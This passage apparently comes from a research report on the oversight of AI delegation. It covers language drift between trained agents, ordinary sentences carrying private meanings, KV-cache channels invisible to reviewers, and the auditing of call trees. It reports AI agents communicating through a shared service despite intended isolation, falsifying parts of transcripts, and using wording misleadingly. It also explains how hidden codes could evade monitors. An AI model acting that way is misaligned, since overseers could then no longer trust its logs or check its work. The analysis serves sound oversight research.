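As long as the callee usually reads words in the ordinary sense ($b < 1/2$), the slope is negative and training moves the caller back towards ordinary wording, so the reward tends to preserve a convention that already works. New conventions are most likely to form where the copies have no settled way to say something, such as how to treat a spell that a player announces and then takes back.

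This protection is incomplete. A callee can often infer the intended task from the rest of the request, so one misused word has little effect on the result. The reward may also favour a code over ordinary language, for example one that fits more information into a limited number of tokens.

Sharing weights can make it easier for a word to acquire a private meaning, because one update can change both how the model writes the word and how it reads it. But the model uses the same weights to read transcripts, web pages and users' questions, and it would misread those if the word's meaning changed everywhere. The private meaning would therefore have to be confined to requests and answers.

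### What keeps the language in place

A pretrained model starts out writing ordinary language, and policy gradients can only strengthen wording that the model actually tries. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J_\beta = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

This favors the ordinary language, because a swapped language earns the same reward and a larger penalty. But training could still favor a swap that raised the success rate enough. Suppose the starting model would write "spells" with probability 0.9 and "attacks" with probability 0.0001. Always writing a word of probability $p$ adds $-\ln p$ to the divergence, which is 0.1 for "spells" and 9.2 for "attacks". With $\beta = 0.01$, the swap adds about 0.09 to the penalty, so it would need to raise the success rate by more than about nine percentage points. The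 penalty also measures how unusual a wording is, so it doesn't prevent a common wording from acquiring a new meaning.

Lyu and colleagues' objective for SERA has no such penalty. It has only the usual limits on single updates, and many small updates can still add up to a large change. SERA's reward for delegation applies directly to the words of the request, but it doesn't measure whether those words are clear.

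Short training runs leave less time for the meaning of requests and answers to drift. Gandhi and colleagues compared RAO's variants after 100 training steps, and to produce the transcripts they trained only a small set of added weights. Clear requests from their models would therefore be weak evidence about runs many times longer.

A callee that also serves human users has to keep reading ordinary questions correctly, at least if its training continues to include them. Freezing the callee is a stronger safeguard, since a frozen callee can't learn a private code from the caller. But the caller still learns whatever wording gets the best work out of that particular model. If the callee happened to search more thoroughly when a request called spells "incidents", training would reward the caller for using that word. It would mislead a person reading the request, even though its effect on the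 callee was stable.

### Agents that started without a language

Most of the direct evidence on these questions comes from experiments between 2017 and 2020 with networks that were tiny by current standards. These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens in a large language model.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents that started with no language. One agent saw one of 64 objects, which varied in colour, shape and style, with four options for each. The other had to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape, by exchanging single symbols with the first agent over two rounds. Both earned the same reward for a correct final answer. The researchers held back a fifth of the objects for testing.

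| Symbols for questions and answers | Answering agent's memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Kept between rounds | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | Kept between rounds | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4 | Erased between rounds | 100% | 74.4% |

When the answering agent had many symbols, it mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a filled red triangle. With 12 answer symbols, the meaning of the second answer depended on the first, so no symbol could be translated alone. Each symbol got a consistent meaning only under the tightest limits, where an answer of 1 meant blue if the question was about colour and triangle if it was about shape.

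All three codes earned full reward in training, as expected from the relabelling argument. The last row is mildly encouraging for delegation, because an agent whose memory is erased resembles a callee with a fresh context. Neither can rely on earlier messages, so each message has to make sense alone. But Kottur and colleagues changed the memory and the number of symbols together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Even a consistent code isn't English, and a person would have to work out a dictionary to read it.

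### Agents that started with English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one agent to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German. They first trained each agent separately on translated talks, so both had learned English before they were trained together on image captions. In the joint training, the first agent's reward was the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, with no direct check on the English in between.

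Lee and colleagues had human translations in all three languages, so they could measure task performance and drift separately. The BLEU scores below measure overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100.

| Training on captions | Final German | English in between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Second agent only | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both agents | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 27.67 | 23.60 |
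| Both, with rewards for likely English and for matching the image | 28.08 | 24.75 |

When both agents learned together, the German score improved by 8.2 points and the English score fell by more than half. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several more times. The second agent still produced the German for "an older man". In one trained model, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 test sentences where a human translator had written "child", though no training text used the word that way. This is a real case of the swap described in the relabelling argument, and it affected an everyday word.

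Training only the second agent, which reads the message, achieved about three quarters of the improvement in German without any drift. Moonshot does the reverse, training the agent that writes the message and freezing the one that reads it.

Rewarding likely English restored most of the English score, but fluent sentences could still lose content. In the example, the agent now wrote about an old man in a jacket, but both the English and the German omitted that the jacket was black. Also rewarding English that let another network pick out the right image helped preserve such details. Both rewards also improved the German, possibly because they kept the agents from settling on a poor code early in training.

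Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the translation game with another training method and got a similar result. The German gained 11.3 points and the English lost 10.2. In their remedy, a copy of the first agent, the teacher, trains with its partner and then translates a set of sentences. The original agent, the student, imitates these translations for a limited number of steps, and a new copy of the student becomes the next teacher. Limited imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than odd ones, and after most cycles the student's English was more natural than its teacher's. With this remedy, the German improved by 12.6 points with no loss of English.

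When the researchers stopped these cycles after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving. The cycles had held back the drift without removing its cause, so a developer who keeps requests readable during one stage of training can't assume they will stay readable through the next.

Mixing in human text during training also reduces drift if it is given enough weight. With a small weight on imitating human translations, the English still drifted. A weight 50 times larger preserved the English slightly better than the alternating method did, but lowered the German score by 3.6 points. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, reports a weakness in each method and combines the two. Mixing in human text can lead to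 a collapse late in training, and the alternating method makes the model worse at predicting human-written text.

### Ordinary sentences with private meanings

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested whether people would act on a message as the trained partner does, which overlap with a human translation can't show. A speaker saw two similar pictures and described one, and a listener had to choose the right picture. Guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers trained each speaker together with a listener, then gave the speaker's messages to people.

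| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to write captions | 77% | 78% |
| Trained only by reward, without English | 98% | 50% |
| Caption writer, then trained by reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 79% | 69% |
| Chooses among a fixed caption writer's sentences | 83% | 86% |

People did better with the penalty than without it, but still worse than with the caption writer before any reward training. The best of these speakers kept its caption model fixed, generated 20 captions with it, and used the reward only to learn which one to send.

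Messages can drift from their ordinary meaning even when the speaker only chooses among sentences written by people. In a further experiment, the speaker could send only captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent English and, to its writer, true. When training changed only the choice of caption, people identified the target slightly more often than the trained listener did (92% against 88%). When training also changed how both agents processed images, the listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly. The agents had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

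Text that reads normally can carry information that a human reader doesn't notice. Requests and answers can therefore depart from their ordinary meaning without any odd wording to alert a person checking them.

Lazaridou and colleagues then replaced the learning listener with one that stayed fixed after training on human captions, the small-scale equivalent of a frozen callee. One speaker that chose among captions succeeded 93% of the time with the fixed listener and 86% with people. Another, which learned to caption while learning to earn the reward, succeeded 80% of the time with the fixed listener and 68% with people. People did better with three of the four speakers than they had when the listener was also learning, and slightly worse with the fourth. However, the speakers still learned to suit the fixed listener more than they suited people.

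*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) found that two negotiating agents diverged from human language when reinforcement learning updated both of them. The agents had to divide some books, hats and balls, and each knew only how much the items were worth to itself. They first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. To avoid the divergence, the researchers then trained only one agent by reinforcement learning, against a fixed copy that still imitated people. They also added a step of imitating human dialogue after every four reinforcement learning updates.

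The agent's language stayed fairly close to human usage. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The agent's average score against its frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Its score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because more of them walked away without a deal.

Lewis and colleagues describe habits that worked on the frozen partner but annoyed people, such as repeating the same demand in new words. A version that also planned ahead sometimes opened with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, such phrases usually come at the end, so the agent had probably learned that they make acceptance more likely. "Deal" prompted the frozen partner to accept, though to a person it meant that the negotiation was over. Negotiators have partly opposed interests, unlike a caller and its callee, so the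 agent had more to gain from misleading wording. But a caller can also learn to use phrases as cues whenever they make a frozen callee work better.

### Written reasoning in large models

The reasoning that large language models write before answering is also text that no person has to understand when the models are trained on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the later model R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. This reward keeps the text in one language, but it can't penalize the use of a familiar word with a new meaning.

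That second kind of change may have appeared in OpenAI's model o3. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that o3's private reasoning used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in unusual ways. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it was harder for an observer to detect what the model was doing, for example from its reasoning. This can happen because a model writes less or leaves things out, so a decrease alone doesn't show that words have changed their meaning.

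How private reasoning changes under training is only a partial guide to how requests will change, because the same instance writes and reads its private reasoning. It can use a label such as "case B" that it defined thousands of tokens earlier. An isolated callee would not have seen the definition, so the label would fail in a request and the reward would discourage using it there.

Isolating a callee from its caller's conversation protects against shorthand that depends on that conversation, but not against language habits that training has built into the weights, because every copy has them. A fresh callee can read a request that mixes Chinese and English as well as its caller can. If o3 used its odd words consistently across many tasks, another copy might understand them without explanation.

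Requests also make up a small part of what a delegating model writes, and they often resemble the instructions in its training data. Both facts may slow their drift from ordinary meaning. But training that makes the model's private reasoning terse or strange changes the same weights that produce its requests, so the requests could become terse or strange too.

### What delegation experiments have measured

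The main texts on RAO and SERA don't report measuring whether people can understand the requests, or whether the requests become harder to understand during training. The closest measurement in the delegation experiments is Sun and colleagues' rate of branches that stayed in scope. A small language model judged whether each branch stayed in scope, so the rate measures how often the callee did what another model took the request to mean.

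The meaning of a request has more room to drift in some of RAO's tasks than in others. In the crafting game, the program that checks each callee fixes the meaning of the item names and numbers in a request, although the caller can add a free-text note. In the transcript and web research tasks, the whole request is free text.

For free-text requests, RAO's judge, GPT-5-mini, acts as an outside reader because its weights don't change during training. If a caller wrote "attacks" and the callee listed spells, the judge would probably fail the callee, and training would move the callee back towards the ordinary reading. The pressure on the caller is weaker, because in web research a root that gets the right answer loses no reward when the judge fails one of its callees.

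SERA's criteria have less of this protection, because their meaning depends on how a copy of the model interprets them. If the copies that write and apply a criterion both use "complete" to mean "confident", the ranking loss is the same as if the criterion had used the word "confident".

An outside judge can catch a callee that does something other than what the request appears to ask for. But it would probably approve a callee that does what the request says and also acts on something extra that only the copies associate with the wording, as the listener did with Mike's hat.

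## Whether checking each call checks the whole

Someone who approves each call can still be wrong about the whole, even if the models interpret every request and return exactly as a person would. A callee may have information that was not in its request, the person may be unable to judge a return, or the requests may leave out the purpose of the original question. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from models not trained to delegate.

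### What reaches a callee besides its request

How isolated the calls are from one another depends as much on the software around the models as on the models themselves. A folded branch inherits its caller's whole context. Callees can read each other's variables if they share a Python session, and leave files for one another if they share a disk. A developer can log all of this, but someone who reads only the requests and returns won't see it.

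Copies of a model can also exchange internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. For every token, each layer of a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model stores these in its KV cache and uses them to generate each new token. If a callee receives its caller's cache, it can continue as though it had processed the caller's text itself. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists nine methods that pass on caches.

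*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system of four agents that all run on the same model. The first is a planner and the last, the solver, writes the answer. The first three write no words at all. Each reads its input and then takes a number of latent reasoning steps, in which the model produces a new list of numbers from its last layer without turning it into a word. If $C_i$ stands for the cache that agent $i$ hands to the next one, then

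$$C_i = [\,C_{i-1},\; R_i,\; T_i\,]$$

The brackets mean the software joins the three pieces end to end. The agent inherited $C_{i-1}$, which is empty for the planner. It added $R_i$ by reading its own input and $T_i$ by taking its latent steps.

Suppose each of the first three agents reads 300 tokens and takes 40 latent steps. The solver then inherits a cache with 1,020 positions. A person can read the text behind 900 of them, but the other 120, which hold everything the agents worked out, have no text. The person therefore has no return to compare with a request, and can't tell whether the planner made a mistake or the solver ignored a good plan. The agents also aren't isolated, because each receives everything the earlier ones accumulated rather than a selection made for its subtask. An inherited prefix is much less of a problem, since a person can read the words that produced its cache.

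Someone could train a decoder to turn caches back into words, but would then have to show that the decoder leaves nothing out. Measures meant to protect caches could make this harder. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on detecting tampering with caches sent between agents, mentions a privacy method called LCGuard. LCGuard transforms caches before agents send them to make sensitive inputs harder for an attacker to recover, and it would probably make them harder for an auditor to recover too.

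So far developers seem to have little reason to give up text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) states that agents in all deployed systems of this kind communicate in natural language. It cites gains on reasoning tests from trained channels, but also a controlled study in which activations matched but never beat text. Another study it cites found that agents can appear to communicate through activations while the channel carries little information. If training makes activation channels clearly better or more efficient than text, developers will have to choose between that gain and a readable interface.

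Developers may fail to keep agents apart even when they intend to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers an incident at OpenAI in July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

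The agents in this incident were working on separate evaluation tasks, and OpenAI had not set them up as callers and callees, so this was a failure of separation rather than an example of trained delegation. But it is relevant to any execution tree whose callees share a service, because they may be able to communicate through that service even if nobody designed it as a channel. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an auditor can't assume that the log is accurate.

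Developers can partly test for isolation by giving the exact logged request to many fresh copies, each in a clean environment. If the original callee returned facts that the fresh copies never produce, those facts may have come through a side channel. The test would miss a side channel that only confirms what the callee would probably have answered anyway.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

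Isolation helps with checking because it limits what could have influenced a call's return. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much it helps in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They call reasoning faithful if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. If they don't, a person can check every step and still learn little about why the model answered as it did.

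One study compared three ways of prompting the same model. With chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one text. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and answered them, also in one text. With factored decomposition, it wrote subquestions, answered each in a separate context, and then received the list of answers along with the original question. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and concludes that The Shins came first.

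Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect measures. They cut the reasoning off after each step to see how early the model would give its final answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model regenerate the steps after it, and checked whether the answer changed. Finally, they added a user remark suggesting a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell. The test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

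| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Higher values in the second and third rows, and lower values in the last, suggest more faithful reasoning.

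The middle column, where the model writes subquestions but answers them in one context, helps separate the effect of subquestions from that of isolation. Subquestions alone raise the share of answers changed by a mistake from 9.6% to 28.7%, which is most of the total increase. Isolation is what protects against the user's suggestion, because subquestions in one context made the model more vulnerable to it than chain of thought did. A callee can't be swayed by a suggestion that isn't in its context. The suggestion is still in the context for the last step, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

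The measure based on inserted mistakes wrongly counts a model as unfaithful when it notices a mistake, corrects it and keeps its answer. Checking the steps is more worthwhile when a model relies more on each one. It is also more necessary, because a real mistake is then more likely to spoil the result.

Separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought, though the model still did better than when it answered directly after seeing examples (79.7%). Some of the loss probably came from poor subquestions. The model sometimes wrote ones that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them when it got no useful answer. At other times the subanswers supported more than one option and the model picked one without explaining why, so a person could confirm every subanswer and still not know why the model chose its final answer.

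Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one model without training it to decompose questions, and they didn't know whether such training would remove the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. Training on outcomes alone could weaken the protection if the caller learned to pass the suggestion on. Their experiments showed that the final answer depended more on the steps, but they had no human checkers, so they didn't test whether a person could tell good steps from bad ones.

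### A purpose lost in the split

Later studies gave the subtasks to people. In one of them, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 0.8. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as a clear warning about safety tasks.

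Xu and colleagues tested this method on questions where the model had been least confident. The table gives results for five of their tests:

| Test | People alone | Model alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need web search | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Questions about long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
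| Deception, three sets of questions | 57%, 17% and 100% | not given | 0% on all three |

The method worked best on factual questions with several independent parts that a person can look up separately, such as finding a politician who took office in the same year as two other events. The gain on the stories is less impressive, because people answered almost none of those subtasks and the result only equalled the model's own score. The samples are also small. A ten-point difference on the factual questions is about two questions, and each deception set had at most ten.

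Xu and colleagues found the cause of the failure on deception by reading the subtasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The question was whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds, groundcover plants and ways to keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all with high confidence, and sent none to a person.

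Someone could read and understand every request about gardening and confirm that each answer was good advice, and no callee would need hidden information. The final answer would still be wrong because none of the subtasks covered the assistant's conduct. This is a failure of composition, so checking individual returns more carefully can't correct it. Subtasks that look harmless individually can also serve a harmful overall task.

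Xu and colleagues suggest recognising deception tasks in advance and telling the model to write subtasks about behaviour, such as whether the assistant's actions match its stated goal. Shi and colleagues tried a related remedy, a version of the method in which the model states the overall objective and explains how each subtask contributes to it. They tested it on 3,957 questions from eight collections, comparing the most common answer among three people with and without this help.

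Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini, the model providing the help, got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Oversight most needs independent judgment on those questions. In one collection, the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of doing their own. Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they assigned participants to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The result suggests that keeping the purpose in view isn't enough if the interface encourages people to accept the model's answers.

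### The arithmetic of auditing a tree

Large execution trees make both correctness and checking harder. If a task needs 100 calls, each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, and the final answer is right only if they all succeed, then its probability of being right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To reach 95%, each call would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Real call trees may do better, because some calls don't matter and a caller can detect and correct a bad result. If errors tend to occur together, more attempts will also be free of errors.

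The same calculation applies to people who check calls. A reviewer who judges each of 100 calls correctly 99% of the time, independently, has a 37% chance of judging all of them correctly.

Reviewers of large trees will often have to sample. If every instance above depth 4 starts three callees, the tree has $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ calls, counting the one that handles the original task. If one call is bad, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a $10/121$ chance of finding it, or about 8%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check 115. With 300 callees, the maximum for Moonshot's K2.6 swarm, a reviewer who checks ten would find a single bad one about 3% of the time.

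Random checks are much better at detecting habits than isolated mistakes. If 12 of the 121 calls are bad, ten random checks find at least one of them 66% of the time. If a model makes one bad call in every tree, checking ten random calls in each of 100 trees will almost certainly find at least one. An auditor could therefore use samples to find out whether a model regularly writes misleading requests, but not to certify one important answer.

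Redundancy can greatly reduce the error rate if errors are independent. Suppose three copies handle every request and the caller takes the majority answer. With a 1% error rate for each copy, at least two are wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

so all 100 majority answers are right about 97% of the time, for three times the work. But copies of one model share weights, and an ambiguous request can mislead all of them. If half of the 1% error rate came from causes that affect all three copies at once, the 97% would fall to about 60%.

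Even models from different companies often fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, and 0.41 between people's errors and models' errors. The errors of copies of the same model would probably be even more correlated. A human check therefore adds information that a check by another copy may not, provided the person forms their own judgment.

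Automated checkers can reduce the number of calls a person has to read. Suppose a checker flags 90% of bad calls and mistakenly flags 5% of good ones. In a tree of 121 calls with one bad one, a person would have about seven flagged calls to read, and there would be a 90% chance that the bad one was among them.

Such a checker needs a signal that separates good returns from bad ones, and the model's confidence doesn't always provide it. On the deception questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On some of the science questions, it gave every subtask a confidence of 0.90 or higher and still got the final answer wrong. Shi and colleagues got better results on a broader set of tasks. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time for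 Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, with ties counting as half. These confidence scores are useful for deciding what to read first, but they are far from reliable.

A checker can also run code or consult sources instead of relying on confidence, but if it compares each answer only with its request, it will approve all ten gardening answers. The checkers' own work also needs checking. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

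Reviewing the top-level plan is a better way to notice that the original purpose has been lost than checking each call. A person who compares the original question about suspicious behaviour with a list of ten gardening subtasks can see within a minute that something is missing. This review takes about the same effort however many calls follow from the plan, and it can happen before any copy starts work.

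But the reviewer must be able to reject the plan. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study saw the question next to the subtasks, but their job was to fill in or correct answers, and GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer. A trained caller may also have no complete plan to review, because it chooses later requests after reading earlier returns. A person would then have to review each decision as the caller makes it, and any code that combines the returns. Even when the top-level plan is sensible, a callee three levels down may become a caller and split its own task badly.

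Reviewers could concentrate on the calls that matter most by adapting Radhakrishnan and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes. They would change what one call returned, rerun the later steps, and see whether the final answer changes. Calls whose results never affect the answer need less attention. The test requires a rerun for each call, and reviewers can miss important calls when several callees do the same work, because changing one callee's result doesn't change the majority answer.

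## Training and testing for readable requests

A substitution test checks whether a request makes sense to anyone except the copy that usually reads it. Researchers give the request to a different model, or to a person who sees only the request, and measure how much worse the result gets. To test whether the call mattered at all, they can change what it returned.

A worse result doesn't prove that the request was unclear, because the substitute may simply be less able. To allow for this, researchers can also give both callees requests that a person has written for the same subtasks, with the same material. Suppose the callees return what the caller needed this often (the numbers are invented):

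| Who answers | Trained caller's requests | A person's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained callee | 90% | 80% |
| Substitute | 60% | 70% |

The substitute scores 10 points below the usual callee on the person's requests and 30 points below it on the trained caller's. The extra 20 points come from something only the usual callee can use, such as a private meaning or background that the request leaves out.

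### Partners who never trained together

Researchers who train agents to cooperate in games already use tests like this. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn its value only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs settle on different levers, and would match about one time in nine. Agents that haven't trained together do best by choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

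Other-Play trains an agent for strangers by scrambling whatever is interchangeable. If $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their average reward and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, training looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)$$

A convention that depends on an arbitrary label no longer earns anything, since the partner's labels change from game to game.

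Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. Agents that train together easily learn special conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The base method in this table is SAD, a strong way of training agents with their own copies. The extra task is predicting which cards are safe to play or discard.

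| Training | Score with own training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 with familiar partners, so the training reward does not reveal the private conventions. In one pair of SAD agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

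Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a bot trained only with its own copies. The latter had scored 20.99 with agents from training runs that differed only in their random starting point. An agent can therefore cooperate well with unfamiliar agents of its own kind but poorly with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses a related concern, that agents that cooperate across random starting points may not do so when researchers implement the same method differently.

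Shuffling also leaves some conventions in place. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, in the three-player game, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human players. The paper's own method, which starts from an agent that uses no conventions, had much smaller gaps between these scores.

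Other-Play needs a known list of relabellings, and English has no such list. For example, "spells" and "attacks" aren't interchangeable to a callee that has learned to read. The substitution test doesn't need a list, so it is easier to apply to delegation than Other-Play's training method.

### A trained caller with new callees

Liu, Luo and colleagues ran part of this test on a trained caller. In *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a caller with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks and assigns each one to a callee. Training changed only the caller. During training the callees were frozen copies of the original Qwen2.5-7B, and for testing the researchers also used GPT-5-mini, without retraining the caller. Here are four of their seven tests, where "alone" means a single agent with the same tools:

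| Test | Qwen alone | Qwen with caller | GPT-5-mini alone | GPT-5-mini with caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 16.7 | 35.0 | 54.2 | 73.2 |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 31.2 | 70.2 | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| Research with tools (GAIA) | 3.1 | 20.5 | 29.1 | 45.7 |
| Expert exam questions (HLE) | 1.5 | 7.8 | 16.8 | 26.2 |

The scores with GPT-5-mini are higher mainly because it is a stronger model, so it is more informative to compare how much the caller adds. On GAIA, the caller adds 17.4 points with the familiar callees and 16.6 with the new ones, and on AIME it adds 18.3 and 19.0. The gain is smaller on ALFWorld, where GPT-5-mini alone left little room for improvement. In two further experiments, the researchers added a larger callee or replaced one callee with a mathematics specialist, and scores rose slightly on all seven tests.

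So the caller's plans don't depend on the particular model it trained with. This result is weaker evidence about its requests, because the callees see more than the request. The planning instructions tell the caller that a callee will receive only the subtask and the results it depends on, but the callee's prompt also contains the overall task and the results of all completed goals. A capable callee could use this extra text to work out what an unclear request meant. Freezing the callees had also already ruled out a code that both sides learn together. A stricter test would remove the extra text and start with a caller and callee that had trained together.

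Even a perfect result on the stricter test wouldn't show that people can read the requests. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share an interpretation that people don't. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, speakers trained with a fixed listener communicated better with that listener than with people. Failure is easier to interpret. If a capable outside model does well on a person's requests but can't follow the requests that the trained callee follows for the same subtasks, people will probably struggle with those requests too.

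Researchers can't replace the test with scores from an existing reward model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared such scores with transfer utility, a measure of how useful one model's written reasoning is to another. The correlation was close to zero (between −0.09 and +0.02) on 1,761 problems that all 12 models studied had answered correctly.

### Training a model to be checkable

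A substitution test detects unreadable text after training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent such text during training in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). One model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A second model, the verifier, is about a thousandth of the prover's size and predicts whether each solution is correct.

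The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that problem and role. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $h$ be 1 for the helpful role and 0 for the sneaky one. The reward is

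$$R = \begin{cases} (2c-1)(2h-1)\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a helpful prover's solution scores 0.8 above average, the prover's reward is 0.8 when the solution is correct and -0.8 when it is wrong. A sneaky prover would get a reward of 0.8 for the same wrong solution. After each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all earlier rounds, including those that fooled earlier verifiers.

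Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and later mostly unintelligible, and the judges became slower and less accurate. With the game, the judges' accuracy rose over the rounds until the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training. Text written for a small model thus also became clearer to people, but this depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

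Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the original game reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. They avoided most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to be correct, then keep it fixed while a translator learns to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier can check. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, the translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. They suggest that the ordinary prover may also have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They ran no tests with people.

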